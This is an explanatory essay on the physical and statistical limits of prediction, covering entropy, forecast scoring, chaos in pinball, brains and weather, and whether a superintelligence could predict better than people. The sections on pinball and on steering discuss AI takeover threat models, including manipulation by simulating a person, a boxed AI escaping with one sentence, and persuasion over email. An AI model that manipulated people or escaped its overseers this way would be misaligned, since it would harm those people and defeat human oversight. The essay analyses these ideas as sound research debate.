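# Limits of prediction for bounded observers, and whether a superintelligence could do better than statistics

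## What it means to predict a system statistically

A statistical prediction gives probabilities or averages instead of a single definite outcome. Insurers predict deaths and forecasters predict rain this way because they can't follow every detail of what they are predicting. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could. It would know every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and it would be vast enough to calculate with all of this. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

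The passage comes near the start of Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English translation), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that the only difference between the two comes from our ignorance. He thought the human mind, even at its best in astronomy, would always be infinitely far from the intelligence he described. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) fairly argues that people remember the demon but forget that Laplace used it to explain why human beings need probability.

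Laplace wrote that probability is relative "in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge." Suppose one of three urns, A, B and C, contains only black balls, the other two contain only white ones, and someone is about to draw from C. A person who knows only this should give black a probability of 1/3. Someone who also knows that A is white should give it 1/2, and someone who knows that A and B are both white can be certain of black. These probabilities differ, though the draw is the same, and each is correct given what that person knows.

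### Ten coins and eight missing bits

In physicists' terms, the people around the urns know the *macrostate* but not the *microstate*. Suppose someone tosses ten coins behind a screen and announces only the number of heads. The microstate is the full sequence of heads and tails. For a gas, it would be the position and momentum of every molecule. The number of heads is a macrostate, a coarse summary of the microstate. Each microstate has exactly one macrostate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) sets out, but a macrostate usually has many microstates, because swapping a head with a tail changes the sequence without changing the count.

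Replacing the sequence with the count is an example of *coarse-graining*. Physicists can coarse-grain a gas by dividing the possible positions and momenta of a molecule into cells and recording only how many molecules are in each cell. The observer chooses which summary to use. Redish, in the textbook chapter *Probability*, allows even the number of ones in a handful of dice to count as a macrostate.

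Ten coins have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Only one of them is all heads, so an announcement of "ten heads" gives the microstate away completely. The number of sequences with five heads is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

and an announcement of "five heads" leaves all 252 open. To single one out takes log₂ 252 ≈ 7.98 bits, where a bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. This is the *entropy* of the macrostate: the information still missing about the exact state. Before the announcement 10 bits were missing, so the count supplied about 2 of them and left about 8. Lecture notes in the University of Illinois' *Entropy, microstates, macrostates, and the second law* describe entropy in the same way, as the information that people throw away when they use a macrostate. (The physicist's formula, S = k ln Ω, takes the logarithm of the same count, Ω, and puts it in units suited to heat.)

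Entropy defined this way depends on what the observer knows. A second person who saw that the first coin was heads would have four heads to place among the other nine coins, which leaves 126 possible sequences, or about 7 bits, even though the coins are the same.

An observer can still infer a good deal about the hidden sequence from a statistical description. If five of ten fair coins show heads, the chance that the first two both show heads is 56/252, or about 22%, compared with 25% without the count. This calculation treats the 252 possible sequences as equally likely, which follows from the coins being fair. For a gas, the same assumption needs an argument. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, based one on the observer's state of knowledge, arguing that the observer should choose the probabilities that are "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".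 On this view, the rules of statistical physics are rules for reasoning from partial knowledge.

### Error that more knowledge could remove

If some uncertainty is just missing information, a better predictor ought to be able to get rid of it. Statisticians try to mark off how much. Suppose an outcome Y equals some function f of the inputs x, plus noise ε that averages to zero. A predictor doesn't know f and uses an estimate g instead. The expected squared error at x, as EPFL's *Error decomposition* gives it in slightly different notation, is then

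E[(Y − g(x))²] = (f(x) − g(x))² + Var(ε)

The squared gap between f and g is the *reducible error*, which more data or more thought can shrink. The variance of the noise is the *irreducible error*, which remains even if the predictor has found f exactly.

Irreducible error usually doesn't mean that nature leaves the outcome open, because ε stands for everything that affects Y but is missing from x. In the ten-coin example, if a predictor knows only that five coins show heads, the best it can do is give the first coin a 50% chance of heads. Studying a million earlier rounds wouldn't improve that prediction. If the inputs also included a look at the first coin, the irreducible error would drop to zero.

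Specialists call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*. According to the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), neither category is absolute, because changing the inputs or the kind of model can turn one into the other. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, call claims about irreducible error "entirely conditional on information sets". They divide reducible error into errors in measuring the inputs, errors in measuring the outcome, and errors in the model that connects them. They conclude that nobody can know how close a field is to its limit of prediction, because that would require knowing that no useful measurement is missing.

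This is hard to dispute for human lives, which Yan and Rahal mostly have in mind. Physics may be different, because a physical theory can itself limit how accurately events can be predicted. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) contrasts the two cases. A die roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw, and a richer model could in principle track them. In fundamental physics, the uncertainty may be part of the theory, in which case no richer model would remove it.

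Whether more data reduces a predictor's uncertainty also depends on where the data comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example involving two machines and a hidden digit, 0 or 1, fixed in advance by a fair coin. Machine A prints random digits unrelated to the hidden one, and machine B prints the hidden digit. A predictor that must predict B's output but can observe only A is still missing one full bit of information after a billion printouts, while a single printout from B would remove all of its uncertainty.

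Now suppose B misprints one time in ten. The predictor that watches A is still missing one bit about B's next digit. Repeated looks at B would eventually remove about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty by revealing the hidden digit. The other 0.47 or so comes from the misprints, and would remain for anyone who can't open B and see what causes them. So calling uncertainty "irreducible" is incomplete without saying what the predictor may look at.

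### Scoring a probability

Comparing predictors requires a measure of accuracy, but a single probability is hard to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been sensible. The usual measure for a run of forecasts is the *Brier score*, which Brier devised for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes the modern form, which codes each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then averages the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities. A lower score is better.

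Suppose it rains on Monday and Tuesday and stays dry on Wednesday. Four forecasters have each given three probabilities of rain:

| Forecaster | Monday (rain) | Tuesday (rain) | Wednesday (dry) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only how often it rains | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Has some skill | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Is always certain of rain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Laplace's intelligence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

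The skilled forecaster's score is (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²)/3 ≈ 0.05. The forecaster who was certain of rain had the worst score despite being exactly right on two days out of three, because the one wrong forecast added a full 1 to the sum before averaging.

*Calibration* is a different virtue. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 70% happen 70% of the time. The forecaster who knows only the rain frequency said two thirds each day, and it rained on two days in three, so on this tiny record the calibration is perfect. So is that of Laplace's intelligence. Calibration can't separate them, because it doesn't reward telling one day from another, and the Brier score does. (Three days are far too few to test calibration in earnest. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it rained.)

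Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to shade their answers, and a line of algebra shows why this one doesn't. If rain really has a 70% chance and the forecaster states a probability q, the expected score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The first term on the right is reducible, and the forecaster removes it by forecasting 0.7. The 0.21 is irreducible as long as the chance really is 70% given everything the forecaster can find out. For a fair coin, the irreducible term would be 0.25. In Brier's own figures, skill lowered the score for ten real rain forecasts to 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the best single probability repeated all ten times. Both scores are on his original scale, which runs to 2 and gives double the modern numbers.

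### Four reasons a prediction can fail

Laplace's demon is free of every ordinary cause of error, so one way to sort those causes is to remove its advantages one at a time. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) lists three: the demon knows the true law by which the system changes, knows the system's exact starting state, and can calculate as fast as it likes.

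A predictor that lacks the law or the exact starting state is limited by **information**. Frigg and colleagues show that these two gaps have different consequences. They imagine a pond in which the density of fish, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes each week by a fixed rule. An apprentice who has the true rule but only an imprecise measurement of the starting density can't say exactly what the density will be. She can still give trustworthy probabilities by running the rule on every starting density that fits the measurement. A less advanced apprentice uses a slightly wrong rule, never off by more than about 0.005 in a single week. Both apprentices made forecasts from the same 1,024 possible starting densities. Their forecasts agreed fairly well after two and four weeks, but by week eight they barely overlapped, and the less advanced apprentice was giving high probabilities to things that would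 not happen. The pond's rule magnifies small differences, and the same error would have mattered less in a system that didn't. But the example shows that when exact prediction fails, a predictor can't always rely on probabilities instead, because good probabilities also require a good law.

The limit is **computation** when a predictor has all the facts that fix the answer but can't work it out in time. Entropy as defined above misses this case because it counts a fact as known once other known facts imply it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a time-bounded entropy, which measures how much remains unpredictable for a program limited to a set number of steps. A string of digits that is almost fully predictable for a program with no step limit can be almost pure noise for a program with a low one.

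The limit is **chance** if the law and the complete present state together allow more than one future. Laplace assumed this never happens. If it does, even the intelligence he imagined would have to give probabilities, though Frigg and colleagues note in passing that these would be perfect.

Prediction is also limited when making or announcing a forecast changes the outcome. Laplace's intelligence avoids this problem because it observes the world from outside, but a newspaper's forecast of a bank run can affect whether depositors withdraw their money. In the extreme case, an engineer builds a lamp that receives a prediction of whether it will be on or off and then does the opposite. Every prediction given to the lamp will be wrong, even though its behavior need not be random or hard to calculate.

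Several of these can hold at once. We can find which one limits the forecast in a particular case by giving the predictor more measurements, then more computing time, and checking whether the forecast improves.

### Laplace's intelligence and a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, with as much computing power and memory as one likes, but still bound by the physical laws of our universe. This distinguishes it from Laplace's intelligence, although people sometimes talk as though a sufficiently advanced AI would be that or close to it. The definition is deliberately generous, so anything this superintelligence could not predict is also beyond any less capable predictor.

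Laplace assumes that his intelligence already knows the laws and the exact microstate. A superintelligence would have to find the laws by experiment and measure the state with instruments made of atoms. It would also have to store what it learns and use time and energy to calculate, all inside the world it is predicting. It is therefore a *bounded observer*, a predictor with finite measurements, memory and computing time. People are bounded observers too, although a superintelligence's bounds may be far wider. An *ideal predictor* is an imaginary predictor with unlimited computing power and whatever access to information we choose to grant it. It is useful for checking whether computation was the obstacle to a prediction.

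The question of whether a superintelligence would predict better than people is often merged with the question of whether it could stop using probabilities and simply say what will happen. Heninger and Johnson's main argument addresses the second question. They argue that small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so even tiny uncertainties severely limit exact forecasts, however clever the forecaster. They also grant that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting the *statistics* of such systems, which would be an advantage at using probabilities. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but denies that this would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

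A superintelligence could predict much better than humans and still have to give probabilities. Suppose human forecasters have a Brier score of 0.20 on some set of questions, and the irreducible error is 0.10 for any predictor limited to physically possible measurements. A superintelligence might score 0.11. It would have removed nine tenths of the removable error, enough to win almost any contest with human forecasters that depended on those questions.

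## How fast errors grow on a pinball table

Heninger and Johnson's case against exact forecasts depends on how quickly small errors grow in a chaotic system, and they use pinball as their worked example. Heninger (2023) gives the calculation in *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

Heninger ignores most of the table and keeps three round bumpers near the top. Each is a disk of radius R = 2 cm, and the gap between any two is L = 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces off a disk as light bounces off a mirror. Nothing in this game is random, and the ball's path can be traced with a straightedge and compass.

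Now imagine two shots along parallel paths, a tiny distance d₀ apart. Because the disk is curved, the two balls strike it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. A ball that strikes at an angle θ away from head-on was traveling R sin θ to one side of the disk's center. A gap of d₀ between the paths therefore makes a difference of d₀/(R cos θ) between the two angles. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that are no longer parallel. They spread apart for at least 5 cm before reaching another disk, and by then the gap between them is

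d₁ ≥ 2L × d₀/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × d₀ = 5d₀

The last inequality holds because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 5, so after N bounces the gap is at least 5ᴺ times its original size.

Suppose the two shots start an atom's width apart, about 10⁻¹⁰ m. After 11 bounces the gap is half a centimeter. After 12 it is 2.4 cm, more than a disk's radius, so one ball could hit a disk dead center while the other missed it. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict this game for more than 12 bounces, however intelligent they are.

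The calculation underestimates how fast errors grow, because it ignores any error in the ball's starting direction and treats the paths as parallel again before each bounce. For a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks, including the angle between the paths raises the growth factor per bounce from 5 to about 6.9. At that rate, an atom-sized error becomes larger than the disk in about ten bounces.

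The precision with which the ball's starting position is measured limits how far ahead its path can be predicted. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would lose track of the ball at the same bounce as a laptop using the same measurement.

### The price of one more bounce

The rate at which small differences grow is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. If a small gap d₀ between two states grows on average as

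d(t) ≈ d₀ × e^(λt)

then λ is the exponent. When λ is positive and the system keeps returning to the same range of states instead of flying off, the system is normally chaotic. On Heninger's table it is convenient to measure time in bounces, and λ is then at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

The exponent also determines how far ahead anyone can predict. Let Δ be the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. The forecast fails at the time T when the error reaches Δ, and solving for T gives

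T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/d₀)

This T is the *prediction horizon*. The precision of the first measurement appears only inside the logarithm, so Heninger and Johnson speak of "logarithmic returns" on it. If errors grow fivefold per bounce, a predictor has to make its first measurement five times more precise to predict one more bounce. A thousandfold improvement adds only about 4.3 bounces, however precise the measurement was to begin with. By contrast, when a ball rolls across an empty table, an error in its direction grows only in proportion to the distance, so aiming a thousand times more precisely lets a player predict its path a thousand times farther.

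| Error in the starting position | First bounce at which the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 2 |
| 1 micrometer | 7 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 22 |

With each bounce, the predictor loses log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about where the ball is. It can recover that information by taking a new measurement, but not by any amount of thought.

Heninger grants that a superintelligence might predict better than people do after 8 bounces, if it could design sharper cameras and more precise balls. It would need to know the starting position to within about 50 nanometers, the width of hundreds of atoms.

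### Whether an atom's width is the floor

Heninger also argues that no technology could ever beat 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to fix the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. This part is wrong. The principle limits the product of two uncertainties, one in position (Δx) and one in momentum (Δp):

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. Atoms don't come into it. Momentum is mass times velocity, so for a heavy object even a very precise position leaves only a minute uncertainty in velocity. AI Impacts quotes the relation in an appendix to the post but doesn't put in the mass of a ball.

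An 80 g ball moving at 1 m/s covers the 5 cm between disks in 0.05 seconds. If its position is uncertain by one atom's width, its velocity need only be uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ m/s. Over 0.05 seconds that adds about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ m to the error, which is far less than an atom's width, so the position could be known much more precisely.

The best compromise comes when the uncertainty in velocity adds as much error during one flight as the uncertainty in position started with. For a ball of mass m and a flight time τ, that happens at

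Δx = √(ħτ/2m) = √(1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 0.05 / 0.16) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

The two errors together come to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m. The actual lower limit on this ball's error is therefore roughly 10⁻¹⁷ m, about ten million times smaller than the width of an atom. After 22 bounces, that error grows to 5²² × 10⁻¹⁷ m, or about 2.4 cm, so the prediction horizon is near 22 bounces instead of 12. The limit would be an atom's width only for a ball with about a quarter of the mass of a bacterium.

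Heninger's conclusion holds even with the corrected number, because making the minimum starting error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces. Predicting 100 bounces would require a starting error of about 10⁻⁷² m, which the uncertainty principle rules out for any ball that could fit on a table. A real game would also become unpredictable much sooner than 22 bounces, because the disks aren't perfectly round and the launcher is never perfectly steady. Treating the ball as a quantum object from the start doesn't help either. According to the appendix, the spread of possible positions then widens at the same rate as the ordinary error, until the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the table.

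### From pinball to people

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written mainly by Heninger and Johnson, connects pinball to the limits of a superintelligence by comparing three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so nothing could play it better. Chess has a lot of *headroom*, meaning room for improvement above human ability, and computers have been better than the best human players since 1997. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball has little headroom, because the task is nearly impossible for any player, human or AI. How useful an AI's intelligence is therefore depends on how many important tasks are like pinball.

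Heninger and Johnson suspect that predicting people is one of them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is strongest for small groups of neurons. In one experiment on connected neurons from a guinea pig's brain, the uncertainty in their state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds per doubling, an error with room to keep growing would increase about 10³⁰-fold in one second. Other experiments found that nerve tissue can move in and out of chaos. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people, the response repeated with every flash at low rates. Above 9 flashes a second it repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell was normally chaotic but settled into a regular rhythm when the animal smelled something it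 had learned to recognize.

The evidence is less clear for whole human brains. Electrical recordings during an epileptic seizure are chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of ordinary brain activity show chaos or just noise. Even if single neurons are chaotic, their errors may never affect a person's behavior. The errors could average out at some intermediate scale, as the motions of molecules do in a gas, leaving the larger pattern predictable. AI Impacts raises this possibility and can't rule it out.

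From this evidence, Heninger and Johnson conclude that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least in its chaotic activity. A superintelligence therefore could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of that person and sending the one that worked. It would have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as human persuaders do.

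Heninger and Johnson point out that a persuader can't always fall back on statistics when a system is chaotic. Some chaotic systems have more than one pattern of long-run behavior, and which one they fall into depends on how they start. In others, the long-run averages themselves drift unpredictably. They think brains may be chaotic in both ways.

The argument is convincing about exact prediction. If the neurons involved are chaotic, nobody will forecast a person's exact words an hour ahead by simulating their brain. The argument is much weaker about manipulation, because persuaders rarely need exact predictions. An advertiser can't say which customers will respond to a message, but can test two messages and find out which one sells more. Con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts suggests checking how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, but says it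 has not done this.

Chaos in the brain might even make people easier to describe with probabilities. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) reports a computational analysis by two neuroscientists who suggest that brains could use chaos to work out how likely different possibilities are, such as the possible locations of an object that someone can see and hear. If so, the chaos would make each guess unpredictable, but an outsider could learn the overall pattern of the guesses.

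### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger goes beyond the calculation and argues that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Most of the criticism is about this claim.

One objection to the argument from chaos is that it would rule out human success too. People also live among chaotic systems, yet they have built cities and flown to the Moon, so chaos can't be an obstacle to achievement in general. To show that it would hold back a superintelligence in particular, someone would have to argue that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, and it is hard to see what evidence would support that.

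Pinball itself is another problem for the argument, because people can become very good at it even though nobody can predict 23 bounces among the disks. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the bumpers. Heninger uses this in the post to explain why some people are much better at pinball than others. In a later review of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader accepts the mathematics but quotes the writer Gwern's remark that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue.

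The most interesting objection is that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because if tiny disturbances have large effects, then tiny deliberate pushes do too. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke turned this idea into what is now the standard method for steering chaotic systems. It relies on the many *unstable periodic orbits* these systems contain, which are motions that would repeat forever if undisturbed but that the slightest disturbance ends. On Heninger's table, one example is a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks.

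The controller first observes the system to learn how it behaves near one of these orbits and how a small change in an adjustable setting affects it. It doesn't need to know the underlying equations. Then it waits until the system wanders near the orbit. On each pass after that, it measures how far off the system is and changes the setting slightly, so that the next pass lands where the system moves toward the orbit by itself. It has to keep making these corrections because its measurements are never perfect and new disturbances keep arriving.

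A simplified version on the pinball table shows how little precision this takes. Suppose a camera measures the ball's sideways error to within 0.01 mm before each bounce, and a magnet under the table nudges the ball to cancel the measured error, leaving at most 0.01 mm. If errors grow exactly fivefold at each bounce, the next bounce increases this to at most 0.05 mm, which the camera and magnet then correct in the same way. They can keep the ball bouncing between the two disks for a million bounces. Someone who took only one measurement with the same camera would lose track of the ball at the fifth bounce, and if the camera failed, the magnet would lose control of the ball just as quickly.

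The camera succeeds because it keeps supplying new information. Each bounce destroys about 2.3 bits of what the controller knew, so each measurement has to supply at least that much. According to AI Impacts, control in general requires that the controller can push on the same things that the disturbances push on, and that it corrects errors before they grow large. The longest comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that speed, good prediction and strong pushes can substitute for one another. The commenter's example is the hot gas in a fusion reactor, which would escape within milliseconds without fairly simple but very fast controls.

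Heninger and Johnson know about methods for controlling chaos but doubt they would work on people. If heat and quantum effects inside the brain disturb it and chaos amplifies those disturbances at every scale, a controller would have to make atom-sized corrections at the right places in the brain. That may well rule out controlling every detail of what a brain does. But someone who wants a person to sign a contract doesn't need to control most of those details. A conversation also lets a persuader see how the person reacts to each sentence before choosing the next one, much as the camera tracks the ball.

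A controller has to predict a system at least as far ahead as its next correction, and if it loses contact with the system it soon loses control. The reviewer of Heninger's post therefore goes too far in concluding that how hard something is to predict has nothing to do with how hard it is to control. The prediction horizon limits any plan that acts once and then has to wait. AI Impacts describes a story that people in AI safety sometimes tell, in which an AI locked in a box says one carefully chosen sentence to its keeper. The sentence slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories building the AI's weapons. Chaos makes that plan absurd, as AI Impacts says, though it adds that few people's worries about AI depend on it. An AI that could send emails every day and read the replies would not need such a plan.

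Control is also harder against an opponent. A player with a magnet can hold a ball between two disks, but would find it much harder if a second player were using a magnet to move the ball away.

### Plans that take years

Running a company or a country is different from pinball because results can take years to appear. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that superior intelligence has diminishing returns in this kind of work, though they expect AI to outperform people in many technical fields. In most complicated situations, they argue, forecasts become less accurate further into the future, until even the most sophisticated one is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

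They imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human engineers without AI tools, but the AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any, over its human rival. A "three-dimensional chess" plan, with moves and countermoves too complicated for people to follow, would fail because the world is too unpredictable.

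Barak and Edelman support this with scores from the tests Swedish men took when they entered the army. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and economists about 1. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above average, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above average.

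These figures are weak evidence. In the same table, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests that ability matters somewhat at the top. Companies also choose leaders for experience and charisma, which an army test doesn't measure. AI Impacts makes a similar point about charisma. And we can infer little about a mind far outside the human range from differences of half a standard deviation between groups of people.

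AI Impacts argues that the best rules of thumb for an unpredictable situation may be very hard to find, so doing as well as possible can still take great skill, but the benefit from each further increase in intelligence shrinks. On this view, chaos makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than we might expect but doesn't remove it. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with limited AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

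Another reply is that pinball is a bad model of history. The ball can't leave the table, so once the error in its predicted position is as large as the table, the original measurement no longer helps predict where it is. Wealth and technology can build up for decades without coming close to any such limit. An investor can plan for retirement without knowing what the stock market will do in any particular year. Simple rules already seem to capture slow trends that everyone can see, so a superintelligence probably wouldn't gain much by analyzing them further. It might gain more by analyzing new trends, such as those that begin with an invention nobody else has thought of.

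In Barak and Edelman's scenario, the AI chief executive's strategy brings no measurable gains along the way, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Few long-term plans are like that. A company that wants to lead its market in ten years can check its sales every week and change course when they fall. This is more like steering a ball than predicting its path, and an AI that noticed problems sooner than its rivals could do better without predicting any further ahead. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argues that an AI needs to find only one complicated long-term strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them.

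Even perfect steering can't make up for a bad enough starting position. In the comments on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one of Heninger's defenders points out that a superintelligence playing Go by the rules would lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. Similarly, an AI without laboratories or machines could do much less than we might expect from its intelligence. Another commenter replies that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many advantages as they can.

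## How far ahead the weather can be forecast

On an idealized pinball table, a more precise measurement always lets you predict more bounces, at least until quantum uncertainty sets a limit. Better measurements may not keep extending weather forecasts in the same way. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found two separate obstacles to forecasting the weather, six years apart, and people often confuse them, calling both the "butterfly effect".

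Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied three equations that give a very simple picture of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid. The equations contain no randomness, yet their solutions never settle into a repeating pattern. Lorenz showed that in systems like this, two slightly different starting states can end up considerably different. As with pinball, a small enough starting error still allows a forecast of any length. The result also doesn't show when forecasts fail. Lorenz (1982) later pointed out that we can tell the weather is unstable because it never exactly repeats, but that this doesn't show how soon the uncertainty becomes large.

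Lorenz's stronger result, from 1969, concerns flows that contain motions of many sizes. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains it with a low-pressure system 1,000 km across, which contains clouds that contain small eddies. Forecast errors double about every three days for the whole system, faster for single clouds, and faster still for the eddies. Someone who measured the large system perfectly but missed the eddies would soon be wrong about the clouds, and later about the system itself. Lorenz proposed that such a forecast fails within a fixed time, however small the starting error, unless that error is exactly zero. His question about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas, from a 1972 talk, was about this result. His three equations of 1963 can't produce it because they don't describe how large and small motions interact.

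### Adding up the delays

The 1969 limit comes from adding up a series of delays. An error in the smallest eddies first ruins the forecast of those eddies, then of eddies twice their size, and so on up to the largest weather systems. How long each step takes depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes, which physicists call the *energy spectrum*. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the size of an eddy halves, and suppose the energy at k falls off as

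E(k) ∝ k⁻ᵖ

The only way to combine k and E(k) into a quantity measured in units of time is

t(k) ∝ 1/√(k³E(k)) ∝ k^(−(3−p)/2)

Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give this argument as a shortcut to what Lorenz found numerically. Lorenz assumed p = 5/3, the value for ordinary three-dimensional turbulence. Each halving of eddy size then multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the step into the largest systems takes a time t₁, the whole climb from infinitesimally small eddies takes

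T = t₁ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = t₁/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 t₁

Suppose t₁ is 5 days. The step below it takes 3.1 days, the next takes 2 days, and the total comes to 13.5 days. A forecaster who knew everything about the three largest sizes and nothing about the rest would already have about 10 of those days. Perfect measurements of all the smaller eddies, down to any size above zero, would add only 3.4 more. (Lorenz's own calculation gave a limit of slightly over two weeks.)

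A steeper spectrum leaves less energy in the small eddies, so they disturb the large ones more slowly:

| Energy falls off as | Each halving of size multiplies the time by | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| k^(−5/3) | 0.63 | 2.7 t₁ |
| k^(−7/3) | 0.79 | 4.8 t₁ |
| k⁻³ | 1 | No limit |

In the last row every step takes equally long, so the forecaster can always gain another t₁ by measuring eddies half as large. Leung and colleagues dispute this. When they reran Lorenz's model with a k⁻³ spectrum, each step took about 0.97 times as long as the one before. In a fuller simulation the ratio was about 0.85. Both series have finite sums, though the first sum is large, at about 29 t₁.

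The real atmosphere has both kinds of spectrum, with energy falling off roughly as k⁻³ among large weather systems and as k^(−5/3) among smaller motions. Leung and colleagues argue that whether the forecast horizon is finite depends on the spectrum at small scales, so there is a limit in practice to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. The simple sum with t₁ = 5 days is therefore not an estimate for real weather.

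Lorenz's model also drew criticism because it used equations for a two-dimensional fluid, which don't naturally produce the k^(−5/3) spectrum he assumed. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) addressed this objection and, according to Leung and colleagues, showed that the slope of the spectrum matters much more than the choice of equations.

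### What happens at a millimeter

Taken literally, the 1969 result means that any error, however small, has completely different consequences from no error. As of 2024, according to Palmer, nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have this property. Mathematicians have proved that they don't for a two-dimensional fluid with some viscosity, or internal friction, so a forecast for such a fluid can stay good for any chosen length of time if the starting error is small enough.

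Leung and colleagues reconcile the proof with Lorenz's limit. Viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, so the series of ever-faster steps eventually stops. But this helps a forecaster only after they measure and simulate the air down to that size, and weather models are at least seven or eight powers of ten too coarse. A model with 10 km grid boxes would need boxes a millimeter wide or smaller.

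If a superintelligence somehow reached that scale, each halving of the starting error would extend its forecast by a fixed amount of time, as with the pinball table, but the amount would be tiny. If errors in millimeter-sized eddies double about once a second, forecasting one more day requires 86,400 more halvings, which means dividing the starting error by a number with about 26,000 digits. So the atmosphere's limit may not be mathematically absolute, but no physically possible instrument could overcome it. The limit is on information, so faster computers help only until the model is as detailed as the measurements.

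### How much room is left

The familiar two-week figure predates the 1969 argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, which found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model.

Researchers now usually estimate the limit with twin experiments. They run one weather model twice from almost identical starting states, treat the first run as the real weather, and see when the second stops resembling it. Both runs use the same equations, so the second run's only error is in its starting state. Vonich and Hakim cite twin experiments by Judt and by Selz, using models that allow for individual storm clouds, in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found in 2019 that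 cutting the starting error of current forecasts to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

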